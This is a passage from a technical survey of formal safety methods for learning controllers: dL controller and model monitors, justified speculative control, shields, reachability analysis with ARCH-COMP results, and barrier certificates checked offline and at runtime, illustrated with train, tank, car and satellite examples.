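Let CM be the controller monitor, MM the model monitor, sᵢ the state in cycle i and uᵢ the action taken there. The agent may take an action u in cycle i if

CM(sᵢ, u) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The safety theorem has three premises: the safety claim about the model is valid, the system starts in a permitted initial state, and the environment is accurately modelled. The last premise means that after any action the envelope permits, the real plant behaves in a way the modelled plant could. If all three hold, every state the agent visits is safe, from the first training step onwards. But under these premises an exact model monitor never fails, so the agent never reaches step 3. The theorem therefore covers only the restricted part of the algorithm, not speculation.

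Speculation also makes false alarms more serious. In the earlier example, a missed reading caused a false alarm when the one-litre tank had just filled to the top. A fallback controller would respond by shutting the valves or draining the tank, which would slightly reduce performance. Under justified speculative control, the same alarm would allow the agent to open the inlet while the tank is full.

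The restriction applies again as soon as a single step fits the model, but the guarantee may no longer hold. The controller monitor's theorem assumes that the state satisfies the invariant, and an earlier speculative action may have led to a state that violates it.

### Filters, replacements and shields

When a fallback overrides an agent's action, the agent may misjudge the action it chose. For example, if the agent commands acceleration, the monitor rejects the command and the train brakes instead, the agent may record the resulting reward under "accelerate". It then learns that accelerating there is as good as braking, and has no reason to stop trying it. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* therefore replaces a rejected action with a randomly chosen safe action. This makes the outcome of an unsafe command more variable, which should teach the agent to avoid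 it. Justified speculative control avoids the problem by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried the alternative of punishing the agent for each rejected proposal and found that this lowered overall performance without steering the agent away from unsafe states.

Shields are a related family of methods from automata theory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that automatically computes a shield from a finite abstraction of the environment and a temporal logic specification, which describes permitted sequences of events. Like a controller monitor, the shield does not depend on how the agent works inside. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

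The finite abstraction limits how precise a shield can be. If it divides the ten-litre tank into one-litre cells, then at a level of 9 litres the shield registers only that the level is between 9 and 10, so it must forbid all inflow. The controller monitor, which uses the actual level, permits 0.5 litres per second. Cells of a tenth of a litre would let the shield permit most of that inflow, but they require 100 states for one variable and a trillion for a system with six.

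| Method | Basis of the restriction | Treatment of a forbidden action | Response to a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor with fallback | Safety proof in dL | The fallback's action replaces it | The model monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over |
| Justified speculative control | Safety proof in dL | The agent cannot choose it | The model monitor raises an alarm and the agent may choose any action |
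| Shield built from a finite abstraction | Temporal-logic specification and abstraction | The shield blocks or replaces it | None in the basic form |

The shield's main advantage is that it is built automatically. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a simulated grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. The user does not have to write or read the model. The model also matches the simulator because it is generated from the simulator's rules, though nobody can achieve such a match for a real road.

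### The cruise control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested their algorithm on adaptive cruise control with two cars on a straight road. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and the agent can increase the relative speed, reduce it or keep it constant. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for every action in every state. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking could not prevent a crash.

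In one version, the simulator matched the model. In the other, it moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for. The table gives the number of starting states that led to each outcome after 100,000 training steps.

| Simulator | Agent | Crash | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
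| Matches the model | Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden shifts | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden shifts | Unrestricted | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the absence of crashes in the first row. The restricted agent also followed steadily from more starting states than the unrestricted one, though from fewer than 4% of all starting states. From almost all the others, it dropped back until it lost the car in front, which the envelope always permits. In Fulton and Platzer's counts, the restricted agent fell behind more often than the unrestricted one, although they write that it did so less often. The unrestricted agent was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from about four-fifths of the starting states after the longest training.

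Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that rewards the agent, while it speculates, for reducing the distance between the observed behaviour and the model, so that it returns to states the model describes. With shifts in 5% of cases, the original algorithm led to 3 crashes and the variant to 2. At 25% the figures were 18 and 16, and at 50% they were 41 and 34. These are differences of a few starting states, and they do not report how much the counts vary between training runs.

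None of these experiments tests speculation itself, because none includes a comparison with an agent that keeps obeying the controller monitor after an alarm or hands control to a fallback. Either rule might have led to fewer or more than the five crashes in the third row. A 2025 highway driving study tested the method in a setting where the model did not match the simulator.

### Does a failed model justify speculation?

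The argument for speculation is that the limit on acceleration follows from the differential equations of the plant, so if those equations are wrong, the limit may be wrong too. Mitsch says "all bets are off" once the real system no longer fits the model. The proof then no longer guarantees that the permitted actions are safe, and it never established that the forbidden ones are dangerous, since an envelope may be stricter than necessary. Restricting the agent therefore has no proved benefit and may rule out the only action that would help.

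For example, a car's model might cover only straight-line driving on a dry road, with brakes that slow it at 8 metres per second squared. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a stopped lorry, and the envelope permits only full braking. But the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 metres per second squared, so the model monitor has just failed. If the car keeps braking, it hits the lorry at almost 17 metres per second. Easing off the brakes and steering into an empty lane might avoid the crash, but the controller monitor forbids this because the model contains no steering, so only an agent that is free to speculate can attempt it.

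The argument is weak because leaving the agent free to choose has not been proved safe either. Suppose the same car is travelling at the same speed and distance, but on a dry road with slightly worn brakes that deliver 7.5 metres per second squared. The model monitor fails again. Full braking would stop the car after about 27 metres, short of the lorry. An agent that is still exploring might instead accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a one-second cycle, leaving the car travelling at 23 metres per second with 8.5 metres to go. Because the car accelerated as modelled, the model monitor now passes and the controller monitor permits only braking. The car hits the lorry at about 20 metres per second, faster than on the ice.

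The two cases differ in how wrong the model is. Worn brakes are a small deviation, which engineers can cover with a stated bound, as with the train's weaker brakes. Within such a bound, restricting the agent has a proved benefit, so there is no good case for speculation. There is still a case for it when the deviation exceeds any bound the proof covers, because the modelled response may then be useless. Even then, the agent needs a reason to pick the right action out of many. An agent that has practised on ice in a simulator may have one, but choosing at random is a poor substitute for braking.

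A model monitor detects that a step did not fit the model but does not measure the size of the deviation or identify its cause, so the rule in justified speculative control treats ice and worn brakes alike. Rewarding the agent for returning to modelled behaviour makes some use of the size. Fulton and colleagues judge that this works when errors are small and occasional, but they do not consider it particularly principled. They recommend that the system find out why its prediction failed, build a corrected model and derive a new verified controller from it.

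### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents a method that prepares the corrected models in advance. The agent starts with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. In each cycle, the agent discards every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last step, then chooses an action that passes the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates.

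The safety theorem requires one of the candidates to be accurate, but nobody needs to know which. An accurate candidate's model monitor accepts every step, so the agent never discards that candidate. Every action the agent takes therefore passes the candidate's controller monitor, and the candidate's proof shows that the resulting states are safe. The theorem also requires that there is always at least one action that passes all the controller monitors. This can fail even if every candidate has a safe action, for example if one model requires the car to swerve left and another requires it to swerve right.

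The train example has two candidate models. The brakes slow the train at 1 metre per second squared in the dry model and at 0.8 in the wet model. The train is travelling at 20 metres per second with 270 metres left. Accelerating for another one-second cycle and then stopping would take 241 metres in the dry model and 296 in the wet one. Since both models must permit the action, the train has to brake.

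After one second of braking, the dry model predicts a speed of 19 metres per second and the wet model predicts 19.2. If the speedometer shows 19, the agent discards the wet model. The train now has 250.5 metres left, and the dry model requires 219.5 metres for it to accelerate, so it may speed up again. If the agent had kept the wet model, the train would have needed 269.5 metres and would have had to keep braking. If the speedometer shows 19.2, the agent discards the dry model and continues under the stricter limits.

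Only braking can show which model is correct, because the two make identical predictions about acceleration. A train with a kilometre of free track could speed up for a long time without producing any evidence about its brakes. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version that sometimes requires an action whose outcome would refute a candidate model, provided the action is safe under all the candidates. A brief brake test early in the journey would be one such action. They prove that if, in every state, each wrong candidate can be refuted by some safe action, the probability that any wrong candidate remains tends to zero. The train meets this condition while it is moving.

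### If no candidate is true

Suppose leaves cover the rails and the brakes slow the train by only 0.6 metres per second squared. After one second of braking from 20 metres per second, the speedometer shows 19.4, which refutes both models. The train now needs about 314 metres to stop and has 250. It was already too close to stop in time when the agent first applied the brakes, although both models predicted that it could.

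The agent may take any action that passes the monitors of all remaining candidates, and when no candidates remain, every action meets this condition. Taken literally, the published procedure then lets the agent speculate without restriction, so it may even accelerate. An engineer who wants the train to keep braking has to add a rule for this, which no proof covers.

A change in conditions can be just as dangerous, because the agent never restores a discarded candidate. Suppose the agent has ruled out the wet model on a dry stretch, and the train is later travelling at 19 metres per second with 220 metres left. The dry model permits it to accelerate. One second later, the train is moving at 20 metres per second with 200.5 metres left, and it starts to rain. On wet rails it needs 250 metres to stop, so even with full braking it passes the end point at almost 9 metres per second. Each candidate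 was correct for part of the journey, but the theorem requires one that is correct throughout. A single model that allows any braking rate from 0.8 to 1 would have met this requirement, but even on dry rails it would let a train travelling at 20 metres per second accelerate only with at least 296 metres left.

Fulton and Platzer handle one kind of change by restoring the full set of candidates at known transitions. In their simulation, a car first crosses an intersection with another car and then approaches a pedestrian who may step onto a crosswalk, and the agent restores the full set between the two tasks. This works if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

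The guarantee therefore depends on which candidate models are on the list. To make a long list practical, Fulton and Platzer use transformations that change a model and its proof script together. One replaces an unknown braking rate with a measured one, another adds a disturbance to the plant and widens the controller's margins accordingly, and a third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle and requires the robot to stay clear of the whole circle. KeYmaera X then checks each new proof.

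They compared the method with justified speculative control on cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent with several candidate models had no crashes and collected more reward, while justified speculative control had 204 more crashes. The candidates were designed for this kind of error, so the result shows the method's advantage when one of them is correct, but not how often a designer's list would include a correct model on a real road.

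### Agents that learn from images

The monitors described so far receive positions and speeds as numbers, but a camera delivers pixels, and dL formulas about braking distances don't apply directly to pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* adds a trained object detector to extract the positions of the objects that matter for safety. A controller monitor uses these positions to check each action, while the agent learns its policy from the whole image.

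This division lets the safety model leave out everything that affects only the reward. Fulton and colleagues applied the same idea to the video game Road Runner in an earlier system. The monitor needed the positions of the car and the coyote, which the bird must avoid, but not those of the bird seed it has to collect. The agent learned about the seed from the image.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

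- The detector finds every object relevant to safety and places it within a known distance Δ of its true position.
- The initial state is safe, and after any sequence of safe actions at least one safe action is available.
- The plant model covers everything the real environment can do.
- The controller model covers the effects of the agent's actions.

Under these assumptions, every state during training is safe. A second theorem shows that if the learning algorithm would find the best policy in an unrestricted environment, it finds the best safe policy in the restricted one.

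The first assumption, which is the new one, makes two claims of very different difficulty, that the detector's position error is at most Δ and that the detector misses no obstacles. The monitor can allow for an inaccurate position. If the detector places a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and Δ is 2 metres, the monitor computes with 28. A missed pedestrian is much worse, because the formula then contains no obstacle to keep away from, and the monitor permits acceleration. The published system does not include a model monitor, and one would be of limited help, since a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame produces readings that are consistent with an empty road. The proof about the control decision therefore depends on an assumption about a neural network that it does not establish.

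The experiments compared this system with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple graphical environments.

| Environment | Violations, unrestricted | Violations, restricted | Reward, unrestricted | Reward, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X symbols and avoiding O symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
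| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The cleaning task is deliberately designed so that collisions can increase the reward. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new objects, which the agent can then collect. A policy that maximises reward may therefore steer the agent into obstacles. The monitor blocks this because it checks safety without reference to the reward.

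Zero violations also mean that the detector was good enough throughout, but these images made its task easy. The researchers trained it on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a single background at different positions and angles. The objects had a constant size and a clear outline. A pedestrian in a dark coat at night has neither, and the safety proof does not establish whether a detector's error bound holds for such an unfamiliar image, which is a statistical question.

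### Learning the unknown quantities while driving

A finite list of candidates is a clumsy way to describe a quantity that can take any value, such as the slope of a track. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends justified speculative control to models with unknown quantities, and puts bounds on those quantities in the controller monitor. The bounds start wide and tighten as measurements arrive, which makes the envelope more permissive. One proof covers all possible values of the bounds. It also has to show that tightening a bound never makes a state that counted as safe count as unsafe.

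Suppose a constant downhill slope reduces the train's braking by an unknown amount, and each measurement of this amount has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. The readings average 0.05. An upper bound that is wrong with a probability of at most one in a thousand must add about 0.31 to a single reading, but only 0.06 to the average of 25 independent readings. At 20 metres per second, the monitor must reserve about 312 metres for braking after one reading and 225 metres after 25. If the reduction were known to be exactly 0.05, the monitor would have to reserve about 211 metres.

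Each such bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the operator accepts. The agent decides when to use this budget and how to combine the readings, and it can learn to do this well. It must not see the values of the readings while it decides, because it could then measure the slope many times and keep the most favourable result, and the stated probability would be wrong. For a similar reason, it must not reuse a reading in a later cycle.

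Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the entire run with a probability of at least one minus the budget. The budget cannot grow with the length of the run, so this guarantee differs from one that holds with some probability in each cycle. Once the budget is used up, the agent continues under its last bounds.

In tests on two tasks, a robot looking for a bridge at night and an aircraft avoiding an intruder, no shielded agent crashed. In the aircraft task, an unshielded agent crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in testing. The adaptive shield barely reduced average reward in that task (6.6, against 6.7 without a shield), whereas a shield that never updated its bounds reached 4.5. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge, but with fixed bounds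 it never learned to cross.

This premise is broader than a finite list, but it still requires the slope to lie within stated limits and change no faster along the track than a stated rate, and the measurement errors to follow the assumed distribution. The algorithm has a controller monitor and a fallback but no model monitor, so it would not detect the rails becoming slippery in a way the equations do not model. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, it always replaces a rejected action with the fallback.

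### Shields whose model changes

Some other kinds of shield also treat the model as uncertain. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers changes in hidden quantities such as friction or gravity. A neural network infers the current dynamics from recent observations, and the shield filters actions using error margins from conformal prediction. The method needs no hand-written equations and generalised to unseen dynamics in tests. However, its theorem is weaker, since it limits only the average rate at which safety costs occur and does not exclude a violation in any particular run.

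Many shields use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single process with a range of possible ones. The agent's behaviour has to comply with the shield even if an imagined adversary picks the worst process in that range. This resembles requiring an action to be safe under every candidate model, except that the agent does not gain more freedom to act by ruling out candidates.

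The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent more freedom by estimating the probabilities during training and periodically recomputing the shield. In most test environments, it led to about as many violations as a shield computed from the true probabilities, though that shield was less conservative and usually let the agent explore more widely. The first update typically changes the shield so much that the agent in effect has to act in a new environment, and in three of the test environments performance dropped temporarily after updates.

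*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a runtime check of environment assumptions to shields built from temporal logic. The specification states these assumptions explicitly, and when one is violated, a program that learns logical rules from examples repairs the specification. The agent then continues under a new shield instead of an outdated one or none at all. Repair can begin only after a violation, so the old shield must still protect the system during the step when the violation occurs.

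## Reachable sets and barrier certificates for neural controllers

Monitors and shields correct a neural controller while it runs. Engineers can also try to prove in advance that the controller will never need correcting. Two families of methods do this by analysing the trained network and the plant together, with no control envelope between them. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a stated time. A barrier certificate is a function whose values separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones, and it can cover unlimited time. Both proofs apply only to the network analysed, so engineers have to repeat them after retraining.

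### Following the system one cycle at a time

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and repeats the same steps for each control cycle:

1. Bound the network's outputs over all states in the current set.
2. Let every state in the set follow the plant's differential equation for one cycle, under every output within those bounds, and enclose the results in a new set.
3. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state at any moment of the cycle, and start the next cycle from the new set.

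Each enclosure contains every state the system can reach, and usually some that it can't. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time analysed. If one does, the enclosure alone isn't enough to determine whether a real run would reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a small network controls the ten-litre tank with its two-second cycle and aims for a level of 8 litres. It has two neurons, each of which applies the ReLU function. This function returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

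f = 0.25·ReLU(8 − x) − 0.25·ReLU(x − 8)

The tank starts with between 6 and 7 litres. For these levels the first neuron returns a value between 1 and 2, and the second returns zero, so the flow is between 0.25 and 0.5 litres per second. In two seconds, the valve adds between 0.5 and 1 litre. Adding the two lower bounds, and then the two upper bounds, gives a level between 6.5 and 8 litres after the first cycle.

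The second cycle starts from this wider range. The flow is now between 0 and 0.375, the valve adds between 0 and 0.75 litres, and the level ends between 6.5 and 8.75. The width of the enclosure has grown from 1 litre to 1.5 and then to 2.25. After two more cycles, the enclosure runs from about 5.4 to 10.4 litres and includes an overflow, so the analysis can prove safety for only six seconds.

The real tank never comes close to overflowing. The network halves the distance to 8 litres in each cycle, so after two cycles the level is between 7.5 and 7.75 litres. The interval calculation is too pessimistic because it combines a level of 7 litres with a flow of 0.5, which the network chooses only at 6 litres. Once the tool has reduced the levels and flows to two separate intervals, it no longer records which flow belongs to which level.

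One remedy is to keep that connection. With the flow written as a formula in x, the new level is

x⁺ = x + 2·0.25·(8 − x) = 4 + x/2

which gives exactly 7 to 7.5 litres after the first cycle. A larger network has no such simple formula, but tools can enclose its output between linear functions or polynomials of the state. The remaining error is smaller than with intervals, though it still carries over into the next cycle.

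Another remedy is to split the initial set and analyse the pieces separately. If the initial range of 6 to 7 litres is split at 6.5, the interval method gives ranges that together extend from 6.75 to 7.75 litres, a width of 1 litre instead of 1.5. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables, as does using finer cells for a shield.

### Why the proofs usually stop after a stated time

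A tool can compute only finitely many cycles, but its analysis covers unlimited time if an enclosure fits inside an earlier one, because all later states then stay within enclosures it has already computed. For the tank, the exact formula takes every level between 6 and 9 litres to a level between 7 and 8.5, so the range from 6 to 9 is an invariant. The interval method gives a range of 5.5 to 10 litres for the same levels. This doesn't fit inside the starting range, so the method fails to find the invariant.

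More frequent control makes this problem worse, although it usually improves the controller. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a higher frequency means more steps over the same period, and each step adds some error. In the tank, interval analysis makes the enclosure 5.1 times as wide over eight seconds if the network acts every two seconds, and 7.2 times as wide if it acts every tenth of a second.

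One method avoids counting control steps by treating the network as if it acted continuously. It divides the state space into cells, fits a linear model to the network around each cell, and adds an error margin to cover the difference between the model and the network. A reachability tool then determines which cells the system can enter from each cell during a short time step, which produces a finite map of cells and transitions. A program can follow the transitions until no new cells appear, and the answer then holds for unlimited time. Like splitting, this method requires a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

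### The ARCH-COMP results of 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification tools held at a workshop on continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four, because NNV was not entered again. Both editions used the same 12 benchmarks and ran all tools on the same hardware.

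The four tools of 2026 differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and combines these bounds with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but encloses the network's outputs in zonotopes, which are simpler sets with flat sides. immrax uses intervals or polytopes and can run on graphics processors.

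The table shows selected results from 2026. Each number is the time in seconds that a tool took to complete a proof, and a dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
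| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 | – | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | – | not proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 227, for a smaller initial set | not proved | – | – |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the tools have to show that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The network acts every tenth of a second, so the proof must cover 50 control cycles. All four tools succeeded quickly, but their proofs do not extend beyond the five seconds.

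No tool was best at everything. CORA verified the quadrotor in about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of the six initially uncertain variables. On the double pendulum, however, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded and CORA did not.

The tools also found unsafe controllers. Three tools showed that the airplane controller leaves its safe region. In a benchmark based on the collision avoidance system ACAS X, the tools that handled all eight cases proved three safe and five unsafe. CORA looks for such failures by first simulating random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA computes an enclosure for that single run, because a simulation alone is not a proof.

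How a network is trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. The robot navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first.

Two benchmarks, the cart and spacecraft docking, remain largely unsolved. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second requirement spans 500 cycles. CORA verified it only after shrinking the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. For spacecraft docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The requirement may not be the only cause, since CORA's enclosure grew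 out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach could prove the same speed limit when the range of initial velocities was half as wide.

A proof also depends on when the controller acts. The other tools model the network as picking an action and holding it until the next cycle, while immrax models it as reacting continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved in 2026 that the controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a run that violates the requirement when the controller acts continuously. Both results are correct, but each applies only to a system with the timing used in the analysis.

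The set of solved problems barely changed between the two editions. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call them "fairly simple" compared with networks that tools can analyse without a plant.

A controller that receives camera images has far more inputs. To verify one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used an earlier method that replaces the camera with a second network. This network generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The images are 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from 200 by 360. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce images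 that the generator cannot.

### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate avoids following the system through time. Let x′ = F(x) be the differential equation of the plant with the network inserted as its controller. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, define a strict barrier certificate as a differentiable function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

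1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. ∇B(x)·F(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A run starts where B is zero or negative and would have to cross the boundary B = 0 to reach an unsafe state. It cannot cross because B is falling at the boundary. This argument doesn't depend on elapsed time, so it covers runs of any length. The condition B(x) ≤ 0 is an invariant, like J in a dL proof.

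For the tank, suppose the network acts continuously, so that x′ = 0.25·(8 − x). The initial levels are again 6 to 7 litres, and levels below 0 or above 10 are unsafe. The function

B(x) = (x − 6.5)² − 6.25

is zero at 4 and at 9 litres and negative in between. It meets all three conditions:

- For initial levels between 6 and 7, B is at most 0.25 − 6.25 = −6.
- Above 10 litres, B is greater than 6, and below zero it is greater than 36.
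- At 4 litres, B has a slope of −5 and the level rises at 1 litre per second, so B changes at a rate of −5. At 9 litres, the slope is 5 and the level falls at 0.25 litres per second, so the rate is −1.25.

The certificate also shows how much the plant may deviate from its model. At 9 litres the tank loses 0.25 litres per second, so the level still falls if any unmodelled inflow is smaller than that. The bound δ = 0.05 from the earlier disturbed-tank examples is well within this margin.

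The example assumes that the controller acts continuously, so it doesn't cover a controller that holds each action for a cycle. If the network acted only every ten seconds, a tank containing 6 litres at the start of a cycle would receive 0.5 litres per second throughout the cycle and reach 11 litres. The same certificate would still satisfy the three conditions, because they don't include the cycle length. A dL model accounts for it by including the time limit t ≤ ε in the plant.

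### A learner proposes and a solver checks

A certificate for a system with several variables is usually too hard to guess. Current methods use a learner to propose a function that fits a finite number of states, and a solver to search all states for one where the function violates a condition of the certificate. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to its data and tries again. If the solver proves that there is none, the function is a valid certificate. The learner therefore does not have to be proved correct, much like an untrusted controller behind a monitor.

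For the tank, the learner might first propose (x − 6.5)² − 1, whose boundary lies at 5.5 and 7.5 litres. This function meets the first two conditions, but the network is still filling the tank at 7.5 litres, so the water rises through the boundary. The solver returns the level 7.5 as a counterexample. The learner must then move the upper boundary above 8 litres, where the tank drains, and may find the certificate with its boundary at 9 litres.

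Tuncali and colleagues split the search for a barrier certificate into two stages. They first simulate the system from random initial states and use linear programming to find a function W that is positive and decreases along the simulated runs. The solver dReal then searches for a state outside the initial set where W fails to decrease. Each counterexample becomes the start of another simulation, whose data add constraints to the linear program. Once dReal finds no more counterexamples, they use binary search to look for a number ℓ such that W(x) ≤ ℓ at every initial state and W(x) > ℓ at every unsafe state. The certificate is B(x) = W(x) − ℓ.

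The procedure can fail even when the system is safe. Tuncali and colleagues choose the form of W in advance, for example a quadratic function, and a safe system may have no certificate of that form. They also stop after a maximum number of attempts.

In many later methods the certificate is a neural network, which can take more complicated shapes. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, a related certificate which proves that the system settles at a chosen point. The learner and the solver work in the same kind of loop, but the solver works less well close to the settling point. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around that point and prove stability inside it with a linear approximation.

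Such a proof covers only a bounded region. When the system involves functions such as sine, or the network uses tanh, no algorithm can decide the conditions over all real numbers. Solvers for these functions divide a region into ever smaller boxes, so the region must be bounded. The proof must then also show that the system never leaves it.

### What size of system the certificates cover

Tuncali and colleagues applied their method to a simple model of a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The two state variables are the car's distance from the path and the error in its direction. The controller is a network with one hidden layer, and they report handling a thousand neurons. They describe the work as a first attempt and had not yet applied it to real designs. They also assume that the deployed network computes exactly the function that dReal analysed, but rounding in the real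 software may make this false.

Verification becomes much harder when the certificate is also a network and the state has more variables. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, studied a satellite that must stay within a region along another satellite's line of sight as it approaches. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. They used SEEV, a tool for certificates made of ReLU neurons, to check four certificates in advance. SEEV proved a certificate with 4 layers of 8 neurons valid in about four minutes but reached no result within two hours for one with 8 layers of 16.

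Tuncali and colleagues handled a controller with a thousand neurons, but they used a quadratic certificate and had only two state variables, so their result is consistent with the other study's failure at 128 neurons. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of variables and the form of the certificate as well as on the number of neurons.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

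A single run visits only a tiny part of the state space, so verifying a certificate everywhere mostly means checking states the system never enters during that run. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of points to check. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables if the grid covers the whole space, but not if it follows a single path. The future path is unknown, but the states the system could reach within a few seconds form a region small enough to check.

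Their monitor does the following after each measurement:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system can reach within a lookahead horizon, using the plant model and the limits on the control inputs.
2. It checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region.
3. If they don't, it raises an alarm, and a fail-safe mechanism can take over.

The monitor doesn't need the controller's weights. Like the prediction monitor, it looks ahead, but it starts from a certificate that may be wrong rather than a verified invariant, and checks part of the certificate's proof at runtime.

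Their theorem states how far ahead the monitor has to check. Suppose it receives a measurement every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds of warning. If the monitor checks a horizon of h + 2ε and finishes each check in less than ε, then as long as it has raised no alarm, the certificate's conditions hold on the real path for at least the next h seconds. One extra interval covers the delay until a verdict arrives, and the other covers the wait for the next verdict. With a measurement every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that needs 3 seconds, the monitor has to check 3.2 seconds ahead.

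The check can be fast when the certificate is a ReLU network. Such a network is linear wherever the same neurons are active, so the state space divides into pieces on which the certificate is linear. The monitor extends its lookahead region step by step. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe within the horizon and the monitor doesn't have to examine the certificate. If it does contain one, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe state for a piece on the boundary B = 0. It checks the conditions there with linear inequalities, then moves to neighbouring pieces, which differ in whether one neuron is active, until it has covered the boundary inside the region.

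Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on the satellite from 323 random initial states. The table compares the results of verification in advance with the number of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | Verification in advance | Alarms, 40 steps ahead | Alarms, 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
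| 4 × 8 | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | refuted, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found faults in the certificate that SEEV could neither verify nor refute in two hours. Even the refuted certificate caused no alarm in 142 runs with the longest horizon, so a certificate that fails somewhere can still be useful where it holds. The figures for the third certificate are less reliable, because the runs with and without an alarm at 200 steps total only 306.

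An alarm means that a condition fails somewhere in the lookahead region, not necessarily that the satellite was about to leave its safe region. The lookahead region includes many states the satellite would never have entered. A longer horizon gives more warning but makes the region larger, so part of the increase in alarms probably comes from such states. The experiments don't measure how large that part is.

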